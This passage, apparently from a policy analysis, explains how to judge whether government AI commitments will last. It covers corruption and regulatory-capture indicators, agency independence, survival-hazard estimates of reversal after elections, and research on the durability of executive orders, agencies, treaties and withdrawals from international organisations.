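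Transparency International's own test gives a different result again. It divides the gap by the pooled standard deviation of the two countries' ratings, which gives an effect size of about 0.54, with a 90% range from roughly −0.3 to 1.4 that includes zero. The test is stricter because it leaves out the small-population correction. That correction is the doubtful part of the published error estimates, so the stricter test is probably the better guide, and the British lead is best treated as unproven. America's 13-point deficit to Germany and its 21-point lead over China are significant by any of these methods.

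Even a significant gap between CPI scores may be of little use in assessing an AI commitment. Saisana and Saltelli advised interpreting such gaps carefully, and the CPI omits some corruption relevant to these commitments. According to Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI*, the index excludes money laundering and private-sector corruption and does not measure foreign bribery. If investigators showed that the Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial was a bribe, it would in principle count against the American score and not the Emirati one.

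### Slow scores and lawful influence

Perception scores change slowly. In Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), 31 countries have improved since 2012, 50 have declined and 100 have stayed the same. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Transparency International Releases Latest Corruption Perceptions Index* (2026), the American score has fallen 12 points in a decade, which is large by the index's standards but averages little more than a point a year. A fall of one or two points from one edition to the next is well within the margin of error. The World Bank's scores also change slowly, with only about 14% of countries showing a significant change over two decades.

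Some of the delay comes from old data. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* shows that one source for the 2025 index, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's Sustainable Governance Indicators, covers January 2022 to January 2024. That source rates the United States, so part of the American score for 2025 describes a period that ended a year before President Trump returned to office. An executive order can be revoked in a day, too quickly for a country index to be useful as a warning.

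The World Bank recalculated its whole series back to 1996 when it changed its method in 2025, so comparing a new score with one downloaded before then may show a change that never happened. Percentage changes are even more misleading because the scale passes through zero. HistorySaid shows China's control of corruption rising by more than 4,000%, mainly because the previous figure was close to zero.

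More fundamentally, the indices concentrate on bribery and theft, while most methods of regulatory capture are lawful. The World Bank's definition does include capture of the state by elites and private interests, and one of its survey questions concerns cronyism. But these answers are combined into a single number, so a country with few bribes and powerful lobbyists can get the same score as one with many bribes and weak lobbyists. Among the CPI's sources, the African Development Bank asks explicitly about "state capture by narrow vested interests", but it rates only African countries.

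Daniel Kaufmann and Pedro Vicente tried to measure lawful influence separately in *Legal Corruption* (2011). They used questions they had helped add to the World Economic Forum's 2004 survey of business executives. The questions covered both lawful and unlawful ways of buying influence. Their theory explains why a country might have more of one than the other. Leaders have no reason to hide bribery if the public cannot hold them to account. If the public has some power, leaders go to the extra trouble of arranging the same favours in a legal form that voters are less likely to notice. They give up both only when the public is hard to deceive.

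If the theory is right, a rising CPI score might partly reflect a move from bribes to donations and consulting contracts, which would be a serious problem for anyone using the index to judge a rich country's AI policy. But the theory's own measure also records perceptions, and its key data come from one survey more than twenty years ago. Executives may call a competitor's influence undue while regarding their own as normal. The measure also doesn't show whether the resulting policy was bad, which it must be to count as capture.

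In 2014, Oguzhan Dincer and Michael Johnston surveyed reporters who covered state politics in the US about corruption. The reporters generally rated legal corruption, such as favours for campaign contributions, as more common than illegal corruption. The survey would be worth repeating because states now make most of the binding US rules on AI.

### Indicators closer to the regulator

Someone assessing a single agency has to collect the figures separately. Each figure can change for worrying or innocent reasons.

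| Indicator | A change that would be a warning | An innocent cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registers | Many more companies lobby on one bill, and a clause then moves their way | The bill has become more likely to pass, or some of the companies support it |
| Revolving-door counts | Senior officials leave for companies they have just ruled on | Few people have the skills, and companies pay far more |
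| Meeting logs | Developers' share of meetings climbs as a rule nears its final draft | The agency needs technical details, or has started logging calls it used to leave out |
| Budget and technical staff | Testers leave and their posts stay empty while the number of models grows | The work has moved to another agency or a contractor |
| Enforcement actions per year | Cases fall while complaints rise | A grace period applies, or the agency is bringing fewer but larger cases |
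| Formal independence score | A new law lets ministers dismiss the regulator's head at will | Legislators want a failing agency to answer to somebody |
| Evidence in public comments | One company and groups it funds supply most of the technical evidence | A short deadline kept others from responding |

Total lobbying spending is the easiest of these indicators to find, but AI companies' spending could have risen recently without any attempt at capture. POGO reported that members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. US lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but give only one spending total for the quarter, so an assessor can count the companies that lobbied on a bill but cannot tell how much they spent on it.

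Revolving-door counts should separate moves from industry into government from moves the other way. Britain's AI Security Institute made Geoffrey Irving its chief scientist after he had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His move would count as a warning sign in a simple tally, but an institute without such hires would struggle to test advanced models. A single case of an official closing an investigation into a company and joining it two months later is a much stronger warning sign than ten ordinary moves.

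Staff numbers are useful only when compared with workload. An agency with 40 technical staff that tests ten models a year has four people per model. If it grows to 50 staff but has to test 25 models a year, it has two per model. Its capacity per model has halved even though its budget has risen, and a headline about the extra funding would not show this.

Enforcement counts are often too small to support any conclusion. If an agency averages four cases a year and the cases arise independently, it will bring one or none in about 9% of years even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Two such years in a row would be much harder to dismiss as chance. Reading the files helps more than counting cases over more years, because the files can give an assessor something specific to ask about, such as three serious complaints closed without written reasons.

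### When openness looks like capture

Differences in disclosure rules can make the more transparent government look worse. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Britain publishes ministers' meetings, but its statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who work for clients, so it omits a technology company's own lobbyists. US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying but does not require officials in general to log whom they meet. A count of published meetings would therefore mainly reflect who keeps records. It would find many meetings in Brussels and few in Washington, which someone might misread as evidence that AI companies had more access to European officials.

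Comparing an agency with its own past is usually safer than comparing it with a foreign one, provided the rules have stayed the same. A new disclosure requirement produces a jump in recorded meetings even if officials meet the same people as before. Assessors should note the date of any such change next to the figures.

A researcher's filters can have a similar effect. Tran and colleagues left 10,452 short comments out of their study of AI rulemaking, about 80% of them from individuals, because such comments rarely contain much evidence. That was sensible for a study of citations, but an indicator of capture that used the same method would barely register thousands of ordinary people objecting to a rule.

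### Independence on paper

Formal independence scores measure how far the law protects a regulator from politicians. Fabrizio Gilardi's widely used index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the terms on which an agency's head and board serve, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its powers. An agency scores higher if, for example, its head has a long fixed term and ministers cannot dismiss the head over policy. The OECD's indicators for regulators in sectors such as energy and telecommunications run from 0 to 6, and lower scores are better.

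The OECD's sectors do not include AI, but an assessor could apply Gilardi's questions to any AI body in an afternoon. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would score very low because no statute protects its head or its budget.

Scores of agencies' formal independence describe the law, which can differ considerably from practice. In *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared agencies' formal independence with how they behaved, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for specified causes such as neglect of duty. An index based on the statute's text would have shown no change.

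An agency that is independent of politicians may still be captured by industry. Even with a secure budget and a head whom nobody can remove, it could hire mainly from the companies it oversees and accept their view of what is safe. It might also be harder to correct, because a new government could not replace its leadership. A high independence score is therefore better evidence of protection from political turnover than of protection from capture.

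### What the AI indices measure

Several indices rank governments on AI specifically, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that a country will regulate AI well. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, covered 138 countries. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government in areas such as data protection, bias and safety. The index helps establish whether a commitment exists and whether a government has acted on it, but it does not measure who shaped the policy or how often officials enforce it.

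The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranked 188 governments on how well placed they were to use AI in public services, and put the United States first. The index drew on some of the World Bank's governance scores, including regulatory quality, but it mostly measured capacity. A large technology sector raised a country's score, which makes sense for readiness, but such a sector also has more money to spend on lobbying. A high rank is therefore no evidence against capture, and could even accompany a greater risk of it.

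Neither index directly measures corruption or capture in AI regulation. A new index could collect data on revolving-door moves, enforcement files and changes between drafts for the main AI regulators, but it would be affected by the same differences in disclosure as existing measures.

### A short set to track

Six indicators probably give an assessor most of what public information can offer. Five concern the officials and the rule on which the commitment depends. The sixth is a country index, which provides background, and one index is enough because the indices share so many sources.

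| What to record | How often |
|---|---|
| Technical staff per model tested, and posts left empty | Every six months, and after each budget |
| Dates of the latest inspection and penalty, and cases closed without reasons | Every three months |
| Senior officials' job moves and financial interests | Every three months, and at each appointment |
| Companies lobbying on the rule, and their logged meetings | Every three months, when US lobbying reports come out |
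| Changes to the text of the rule and to the law protecting the regulator | At each new draft or amendment |
| CPI score, or V-Dem's executive corruption index for decisions such as chip licences | Once a year, using the latest release for all years |

The assessor should write down in advance what would count as a warning, such as a one-third fall in staff per model. Otherwise it is too easy to read a worrying pattern into whichever figure has changed.

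False alarms are likely even then. If the six indicators are independent and each has a 10% chance of giving a false warning in a given period, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and the chance of two or more is about 11%. A single warning therefore justifies asking the agency for an explanation, while two together justify lowering the estimate of how long the commitment will last. But the indicators are not fully independent. A government-wide hiring freeze could empty the testing posts and reduce the number of inspections in the same quarter, so two warnings with one cause should count as one.

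## Estimating the chance that a new government reverses a commitment

Someone relying on a commitment usually wants to know how likely it is to be in force on a particular date, such as the day a large investment must comply with it. Political scientists estimate this with the methods actuaries use for human lifespans.

The hazard is the probability that a commitment ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used this measure for US government agencies. Survival is the probability that the commitment gets through every period up to the chosen date. To calculate it, an assessor multiplies the chances of getting through each period:

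S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on for n years. A rule with a hazard of 10% every year has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years.

Political hazards are rarely that constant from year to year. Suppose a second rule has a hazard of 3% in ordinary years but 40% in the fourth year, which follows an election. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.97⁴ × 0.6, or 53%, not much lower than the first rule's. But its chance of lasting three years is 91%, against 73% for the first rule. A company with a deadline in two years should take the second rule more seriously, even though that rule is less likely to last all five years.

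### Splitting the risk by election result

The chance that a government reverses a commitment by a given date has two parts, one for each result of the election:

R = T × a + (1 − T) × b

T is the chance of political turnover, a is the chance of reversal if turnover happens, and b is the chance of reversal if it does not.

Take a hypothetical country whose law requires AI developers to report their safety tests. It holds an election next year, and the assessor wants to know whether the law will survive the following term. The opposition has a 50% chance of winning. The assessor thinks it would have a 40% chance of repealing or gutting the law, and that the present government, if it stayed, would have a 10% chance of doing so:

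R = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

The law therefore has a 75% chance of surviving the term. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies across a plausible range and the other two stay fixed.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Resulting chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of turnover (T) | 50% | 40% to 60% | 22% to 28% |
| Chance of reversal after turnover (a) | 40% | 20% to 70% | 15% to 40% |
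| Chance of reversal without turnover (b) | 10% | 5% to 20% | 22.5% to 30% |

The chance that a new government would reverse the commitment matters most here, mainly because the assessor knows least about it. An hour researching what the opposition wants and could get through the legislature would improve this estimate more than an hour studying polls.

The chance of turnover matters more for an executive order that the rival candidate has promised to revoke. If a is 95% and b is 5%, every ten-point change in the chance of turnover moves the result by nine points, compared with three in the example. The result then depends almost entirely on the election forecast.

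### How likely turnover is

A new leader does not always bring political turnover, as South Korea's change of president did in 2025 but Canada's change of prime minister that year did not. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced the CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support) dataset, which identifies the new leaders who draw their main support from different groups in society than their predecessors did. The dataset originally covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

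An assessor can use the data to count how often a country's new leaders have had different supporters from their predecessors. This is particularly helpful for countries without competitive elections, where a change of party doesn't indicate whether the supporters have changed. The data are historical, so they can supply a starting figure but can't forecast the next election.

In the United States, an assessor can get a useful first estimate by counting past elections. The White House changed parties in 11 of the 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, or 55%. It changed parties in four of the 12 elections in which the sitting president ran and seven of the eight (88%) in which he did not. The Constitution limits presidents to two elected terms, so President Trump cannot run in 2028, and the elections without a sitting president are the better comparison. Eight elections are too few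 to justify a forecast of 88%, but they do suggest that the chance of a change in 2028 is above 55%.

Polls and prediction markets should get more weight as the election approaches. Polls taken two years ahead are poor predictors, partly because the parties may not have chosen their candidates yet. An assessor should also check the latest date the election can be held and whether it could come sooner. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, but the prime minister can call one earlier, and a governing party can replace its leader at any time.

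If the commitment is a statute, a forecaster needs to estimate the outcome of legislative elections separately, because a president who wants to repeal the statute may win office and still lack the votes in the legislature.

### Whether a new government would and could reverse it

The chance of reversal after turnover is easier to estimate in two steps. In the example, the assessor might think there is an 80% chance that the opposition would want to reverse the law, and a 50% chance that it would succeed if it wanted to. Multiplying these gives the 40% used above.

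The opposition's promises are the best evidence of what it wants. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A forecaster who had read the platform did not need to rely on the average rate at which past orders were revoked.

Some policies change whenever a new party takes power. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, trace the "Mexico City" policy, which stops American foreign aid from going to organisations abroad that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it, Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden ended it. Trump brought it back in January 2025. Each of the six changes of party since 1993 has reversed the previous government's position, while the 1989 handover from Reagan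 to another Republican left the policy in place. AI testing is not yet that partisan, but a commitment that became associated with one party could become as likely to be reversed.

Whether the opposition can act depends on the veto players. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed veto player theory in *Veto Players* (2002), argued that their preferences matter as much as their number. Two chambers controlled by close allies may protect a law hardly better than one.

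Suppose a legislature has two chambers, and both have to approve any change to an AI testing law. The law's strictness can range from 0 (no testing) to 10, and is now 6. Each chamber has a preferred level of strictness and will vote for any change that brings the law closer to that level.

- If the first chamber prefers 3 and the second prefers 8, nothing can change. Any weakening would take the law further from what the second chamber wants, and any strengthening would do the same for the first.
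- If an election moves the second chamber from 8 to 5, it will accept anything between 4 and 6. The first chamber will accept anything between 0 and 6. They can therefore agree to weaken the law, but no further than 4.
- If the election moves the second chamber to 3 as well, both will accept anything between 0 and 6, so full repeal becomes possible.

The middle case is probably common, and an assessor who asks only about repeal can easily miss it. Adding a president who prefers 4 would not protect the law any further in that case, because the president would accept anything between 2 and 6, which includes everything the two chambers could agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it means that simply counting veto players can exaggerate how safe a law is.

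If a law has an expiry date and the chambers have to agree to renew it, their disagreement ends the law instead of preserving it.

Witold Henisz's political constraints index applies similar reasoning to whole countries. It runs from 0, where one actor can change policy at will, towards 1, where change is very hard. Henisz starts by assuming that nobody knows what the veto players want, and treats their preferences and the current policy as random points on a line from 0 to 1.

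With two chambers and one current policy there are three points. The policy falls between the chambers a third of the time, and then they can agree on nothing. In the remaining two-thirds it falls at one end. The average positions are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so suppose the policy is at 1/4 and the chambers are at 1/2 and 3/4. The chamber at 1/2 will accept anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and so will the other. They can therefore agree on half of the line:

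Constraint = 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

An independent president with a veto would raise the score to 4/5. The third veto player adds less than the second because it is more likely to agree with one of the others. Henisz then adjusts the score for party control. If one party controls all the bodies, the score falls towards 0, but it falls less if the legislature is divided among many parties.

The index is useful for comparing countries, but a score of 2/3 does not mean a 2/3 chance that a law survives. It also gives each country the same score for all its commitments, whether they are statutes or executive orders. For a single commitment, placing the country's veto players on a line takes little longer and is more informative.

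Congress can make even an executive order harder to change, because it can punish a president by holding hearings or cutting budgets. *Between Two Fires*, which studied orders altered between 1955 and 2013, found that presidents were less likely to revoke or amend earlier orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them.

### How long executive orders last

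Base rates, meaning how often similar commitments ended in the past, are a check on these judgements. The research on executive orders is the most directly relevant to AI, because presidents have used them to make much of US AI policy.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis on the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasted depended on its own features and on the later political climate. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in her data and repeated the analysis, several estimated effects switched from positive to negative depending on which other variables they included. Disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it was the most reliable predictor of revocation.

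They then extended the data to January 2021 and used a simpler measure, whether an order was revoked during the next full presidential term. Of the roughly 6,500 orders issued since 1937, leaving out ceremonial ones such as those creating medals, presidents never revoked 74%. The chance of revocation in the next term was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. If about half the orders were followed by a president from the other party, that implies a chance of roughly 13% after a change of party and 9% without one.

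Some orders last because reversing them would achieve little. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the miles already built are still standing. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders with effects that are hard to undo, such as selling land or releasing secrets, compared with 30% of other orders. An order to publish past AI test results would belong to the first group, because nobody can make published results secret again. Reversing an order that requires quarterly reports would achieve more, because future reports could stop.

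An order can also survive because it creates supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that a sympathetic president's order can strengthen a weak interest group, which then softens the opposition to the policy. For example, if a government paid independent laboratories to test AI models, those laboratories would have a reason to defend the testing programme.

### How long programmes and agencies last

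*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracks the spending of every domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end when the partisan make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. The study also covers changes in a programme's size, which is useful because an AI testing programme could lose most of its budget without officially ending.

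Government agencies are terminated more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis found that 251 of 426 US agencies created from 1946 onwards, or 59%, had ended by the end of 1997. The hazard of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. It was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, as veto player theory predicts.

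For example, if an agency has a 3% chance of being terminated each year, an opposing president would raise that to about 5%. Its chance of termination over a four-year term would rise from 11% to 19%.

Agencies were in the greatest danger when one party had created them while controlling both branches and the other party later won both. Lewis puts the combined rise in the hazard at 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentages. Effects multiply in this type of model, so his published coefficients imply a rise of about 385%, to nearly five times the original hazard.

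In a second study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested whether rules that insulate an agency from the direct control of elected politicians help it last. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, normally reviews agencies' budget requests before Congress sees them. Congress has exempted some agencies from this review and given the heads of others fixed terms. The table gives Lewis's estimates of an agency's chance of surviving fifty years, and the constant yearly hazard that each estimate implies.

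| Feature of the agency | Survival with it | Survival without it | Implied yearly hazard, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal OMB review | About 60% | 20% | 1.0% and 3.2% |
| Regulates an industry | 48% | 25% | 1.5% and 2.7% |
| Head or members serve fixed terms | 35% | 25% | 2.1% and 2.7% |

Agencies that Congress created by statute were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than those created by executive action. This is relevant to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no statute of its own. Once Lewis had allowed for fixed terms and similar protections, agencies run by commissions were less durable than those with a single head.

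Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to abolish them. If Lewis is right, insulation would do much less to protect an AI regulator once Congress itself turned against it.

The fifty-year figures are mostly projections, since only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have reached that age by the end of the data. Only 39 agencies were exempt from budget review, including government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts. An AI regulator would resemble few of them. The evidence for fixed terms is also the weakest of the three.

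Whether an agency survives is a poor measure of whether its commitments do. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining work to a new board, so an agency can end while much of its policy continues. An agency can also outlive its policy. Lewis did not count a change of name alone as termination, so the renamed US AI Safety Institute would count as surviving in his data, whatever happened to its work.

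### Where the estimate goes wrong

Base rates for reversal come mostly from policies that few people wanted to contest. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reports that nine newly elected presidents each reversed three or fewer orders in their first 30 days, and that the highest number was Obama's eight. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. The Washington Times (2026) found that after a year he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64%, so a forecast based on the historical figure of about 13% would have been far too low.

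It is unclear whether 2025 was an exception or the start of a new pattern. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 executive orders that Trump issued in his second term up to 22 October 2026, and a Democratic successor could revoke any of them just as quickly. For a contested AI order, 64% is probably a better starting estimate than 13%, but the 64% figure comes from a single change of president.

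Statutes have lasted better. In January 2026, The Washington Times listed Biden's infrastructure law and his law subsidising semiconductor factories as still intact. These two laws are favourable examples, though, because they send money to many states. In July 2025, Congress ended or cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits in another Biden law, the Inflation Reduction Act. A duty on AI developers has fewer obvious beneficiaries than a factory subsidy, so it may attract fewer defenders.

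Historical averages can also overstate the risk of reversal. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Lowande and Poznansky note that the White House called them "obsolete or inactive", so revoking them was tidying up rather than a change of policy.

Reversals are also correlated. Suppose a country has five AI commitments, each with a 25% chance of reversal. The chance of losing all five would be about 0.1% (0.25⁵) if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 25% if all five depended on the same election. Making several commitments therefore protects against a change of government much less than it seems to, unless different people have the power to undo them. Two executive orders, for example, would probably be more likely to be reversed together than a state law and a company's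 contract with an outside auditor.

A law can also stay in force while losing much of its content. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost parts of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health law, its "ghosts". Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some before they had taken effect. For example, Congress repealed the Act's tax on expensive health plans in 2019, before anyone had paid it. In a dataset that records only whether a law is still in force, the Act would appear as a complete success. Such a dataset would also omit the EU's postponement of duties under its AI Act.

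A new government can leave a law in place without enforcing it, so the estimate needs a separate factor for enforcement. If the hypothetical reporting law has a 75% chance of remaining in force, and a 70% chance of being properly enforced if it does, the chance that it is still working is 0.75 × 0.7, or about 53%.

Finally, a commitment can be reversed without turnover. Treating that chance as zero would lower the estimate in the example from 25% to 20%, and in a country with a secure governing party it would leave out most of the risk. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the same party as the signer made most revocations of executive orders, and that in 29% of cases the president who revoked an order had also signed it. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports that the yearly average of reversals was only about a tenth higher after the White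 House changed parties than after it stayed with the same one. These counts include many routine revocations, which hide the effect of turnover on contested orders, but they show that governments often reverse their own orders.

A new minister can be enough to reverse a commitment. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them. If a commitment depends on one minister's support, the estimate should therefore account for cabinet reshuffles as well as the next election.

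## What happens to international agreements when governments change

A new government with enough votes can repeal its predecessor's laws but not its agreements with other countries. It can, however, decline to ratify an agreement its predecessor signed, withdraw from one already in force, or remain a member and stop complying. Most research on these choices concerns trade, defence, climate and human rights, because international agreements on AI are too new to have much of a record.

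### Between signing and ratifying

A government that signs a treaty generally signals only that it intends to join. The treaty binds the country after ratification, which often needs a vote in the legislature and can take years. Ratification is therefore sometimes left to a later government.

*International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (Böhmelt, 2019) examined multilateral treaties from after the Cold War. It found that ratification became less likely when a leader who had plausibly supported it was followed by one with different supporters. The study doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a leader who opposed a treaty is followed by one whose supporters want it.

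A change of government can stop the ratification of a treaty or restart it. Brazil signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under Michel Temer, stopped the ratification process under Jair Bolsonaro, and restarted it under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) uses this example to introduce a study of 350 treaties deposited with the UN since 1945. The study found that democracies with left-wing leaders ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders. But the general gap between left-led and right-led countries became negligible after the Cold War, so knowing whether a leader is on the left or right is now a poor substitute for finding out what that leader's supporters think of the treaty.

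A new government can abandon an unratified treaty by doing nothing, as Canada's did with its AI bill.

### Whether treaties outlast executive agreements

The United States has two main ways of making a binding international agreement. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually rests on an ordinary statute, often passed years earlier, but sometimes on the president's own powers. Both are equally binding under international law.

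*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) compares how long Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements listed in the US government's record of treaties in force between 1982 and 2012. Only 5% were Senate-approved treaties, and about a fifth of all the agreements ended during the period. After controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate, the paper estimates that an executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15% for a similar treaty.

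Those two figures are probably a little too high. They appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the years and can exceed 100%, so they are not quite probabilities. If H is the cumulative hazard, the chance that an agreement has ended is 1 − e⁻ᴴ:

- Executive agreement: 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%
- Treaty: 1 − e^(−0.15) = 14%

Nyarko's survival curves give almost the same pair, 40% and 14%. Spread evenly over thirty years, these are yearly hazards of about 1.7% and 0.5%, which is still a large gap. But the "comparable" agreement is a modelled case, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan. Only 1% of American defence agreements are treaties, so the treaty figure is largely hypothetical.

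Nyarko thinks treaties last longer than executive agreements because a president who takes the trouble to persuade two-thirds of the Senate shows other countries that the promise is serious. Consistent with this, the difference in durability was slightly larger when the president had weak support in the Senate. Treaties then had a hazard of ending about 73% lower than executive agreements, compared with about 69% lower when support was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

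Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replied that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. When an agreement expires on schedule, it drops off the government's list, and Nyarko's method counts that as a breakdown. In a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, Koremenos had found that more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have one.

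Some of these short agreements were part of long, successful partnerships. The United States and Taiwan made four executive agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although cooperation continued. A fixed term can also make an agreement possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas, which Brazil wanted to lock in but the growing African producers did not. They could all accept quotas that would soon be renegotiated. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

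Koremenos also points out that a country may willingly join a permanent treaty because it requires so little change. In her view, the coffee agreements required a bigger change in American policy than the international convention against racial discrimination did, though the convention has no end date.

This is a serious objection. Nyarko compared agreements within subject areas, which removes part of the problem, but two agreements on the same subject can still have different terms. The finding that agreements approved by two-thirds of the Senate remain legally in force longer is still a useful description. But Nyarko has not shown that putting a particular agreement into treaty form would make it last longer, and the data do not record whether the parties complied. A better test would count only the agreements that ended before their scheduled date.

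### Alliances, trade and arms orders

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) used bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 to test whether a country was more likely to abandon an alliance early if power had passed to a leader with different supporters. Non-democracies were more likely to do so, but in democracies such a change had no effect on the chance of an early exit.

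Although democracies change leaders often, Leeds and Mattes (2022) found them steadier than non-democracies on alliances, UN votes and economic sanctions. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, they argue that democratic elections and policymaking rules limit both a new leader's reasons for changing course and the opportunities to do so. On trade, however, a new leader with different supporters made change more likely in democracies too. An AI agreement that restricts chip sales may behave more like trade policy than like an alliance, because it costs particular companies money and they will lobby the new government about it.

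Turnover also had less effect than expected on arms purchases. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expected a country to order fewer weapons from its existing suppliers after a change of leader, because the suppliers would be less sure how the new leader would use them. Data from 1950 to 2022 showed no consistent fall, even when the ruling coalition changed or in autocracies where one person held most of the power. Exporters may keep supplying a leader they don't yet know because they use arms sales to gain influence.

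Large changes in both directions can average out to no effect. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, Russia and China kept supplying weapons, but Israel and South Korea, which had supplied some in the previous five years, no longer appeared in the records Mehrl consulted. Because new arms orders are new deals, the result is only indirect evidence about whether governments keep existing agreements.

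Agreements between rivals may be less likely to survive a change of government in a democracy than agreements between allies. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes a study of international disputes from 1918 to 2007, which found that disputes were more likely to escalate when a democracy had a new leader from a different party. The researchers think foreign rivals test such leaders to find out how firm they are. The study did not examine agreements, so applying its findings to them is an inference.

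### How often countries leave

Countries rarely withdraw from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase (*Exit from International Organizations*, 2025, summarised in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, 2026). They also found that about 90% of threats to withdraw did not lead to withdrawal, and that about half of the countries that left later returned.

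One view is that governments use withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. The countries most likely to do this want different policies from the other members and are losing power relative to them, so they expect to have less leverage if they wait. In 2018 President Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The United States negotiated lower costs for itself and then cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

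The 90% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a threat to leave can force the other members to dilute the agreement even if the country stays. Someone relying on an agreement should watch what the members offer to keep a dissatisfied government in.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal from international organisations and populism or nationalism. Many populist governments criticise these organisations but stay in them. However, their research on nationalism covers 1975 to 2014, according to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations* (2024), so it ends before the Brexit referendum and Trump's first term. A long-run average across nearly 200 countries is a reasonable starting point for predicting withdrawal by a country with no history of leaving, but it is a poor guide to the United States since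 2017.

One departure does not usually lead to others, though the exit of a powerful country can. Eight countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization between 2012 and 2017 after Britain withdrew. Organisations normally survive such losses. The 2024 study of 532 organisations found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of collapse, but the exit of founding members did. Organisations that lost economically powerful members were more likely to survive, perhaps because the remaining members then reformed the organisation or found it easier to agree.

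These findings concern formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. A loose declaration has no formal membership, so data like these would not show a government abandoning it.

### UNESCO and the 66 bodies

The United States has twice left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and is about to leave again. The Reagan administration gave notice in 1983, and the country returned in 2003 under George W. Bush. It left again in 2018 under Trump, complaining of bias against Israel, and returned in 2023 under Biden, partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards. In 2025 Trump announced a third departure, effective 31 December 2026.

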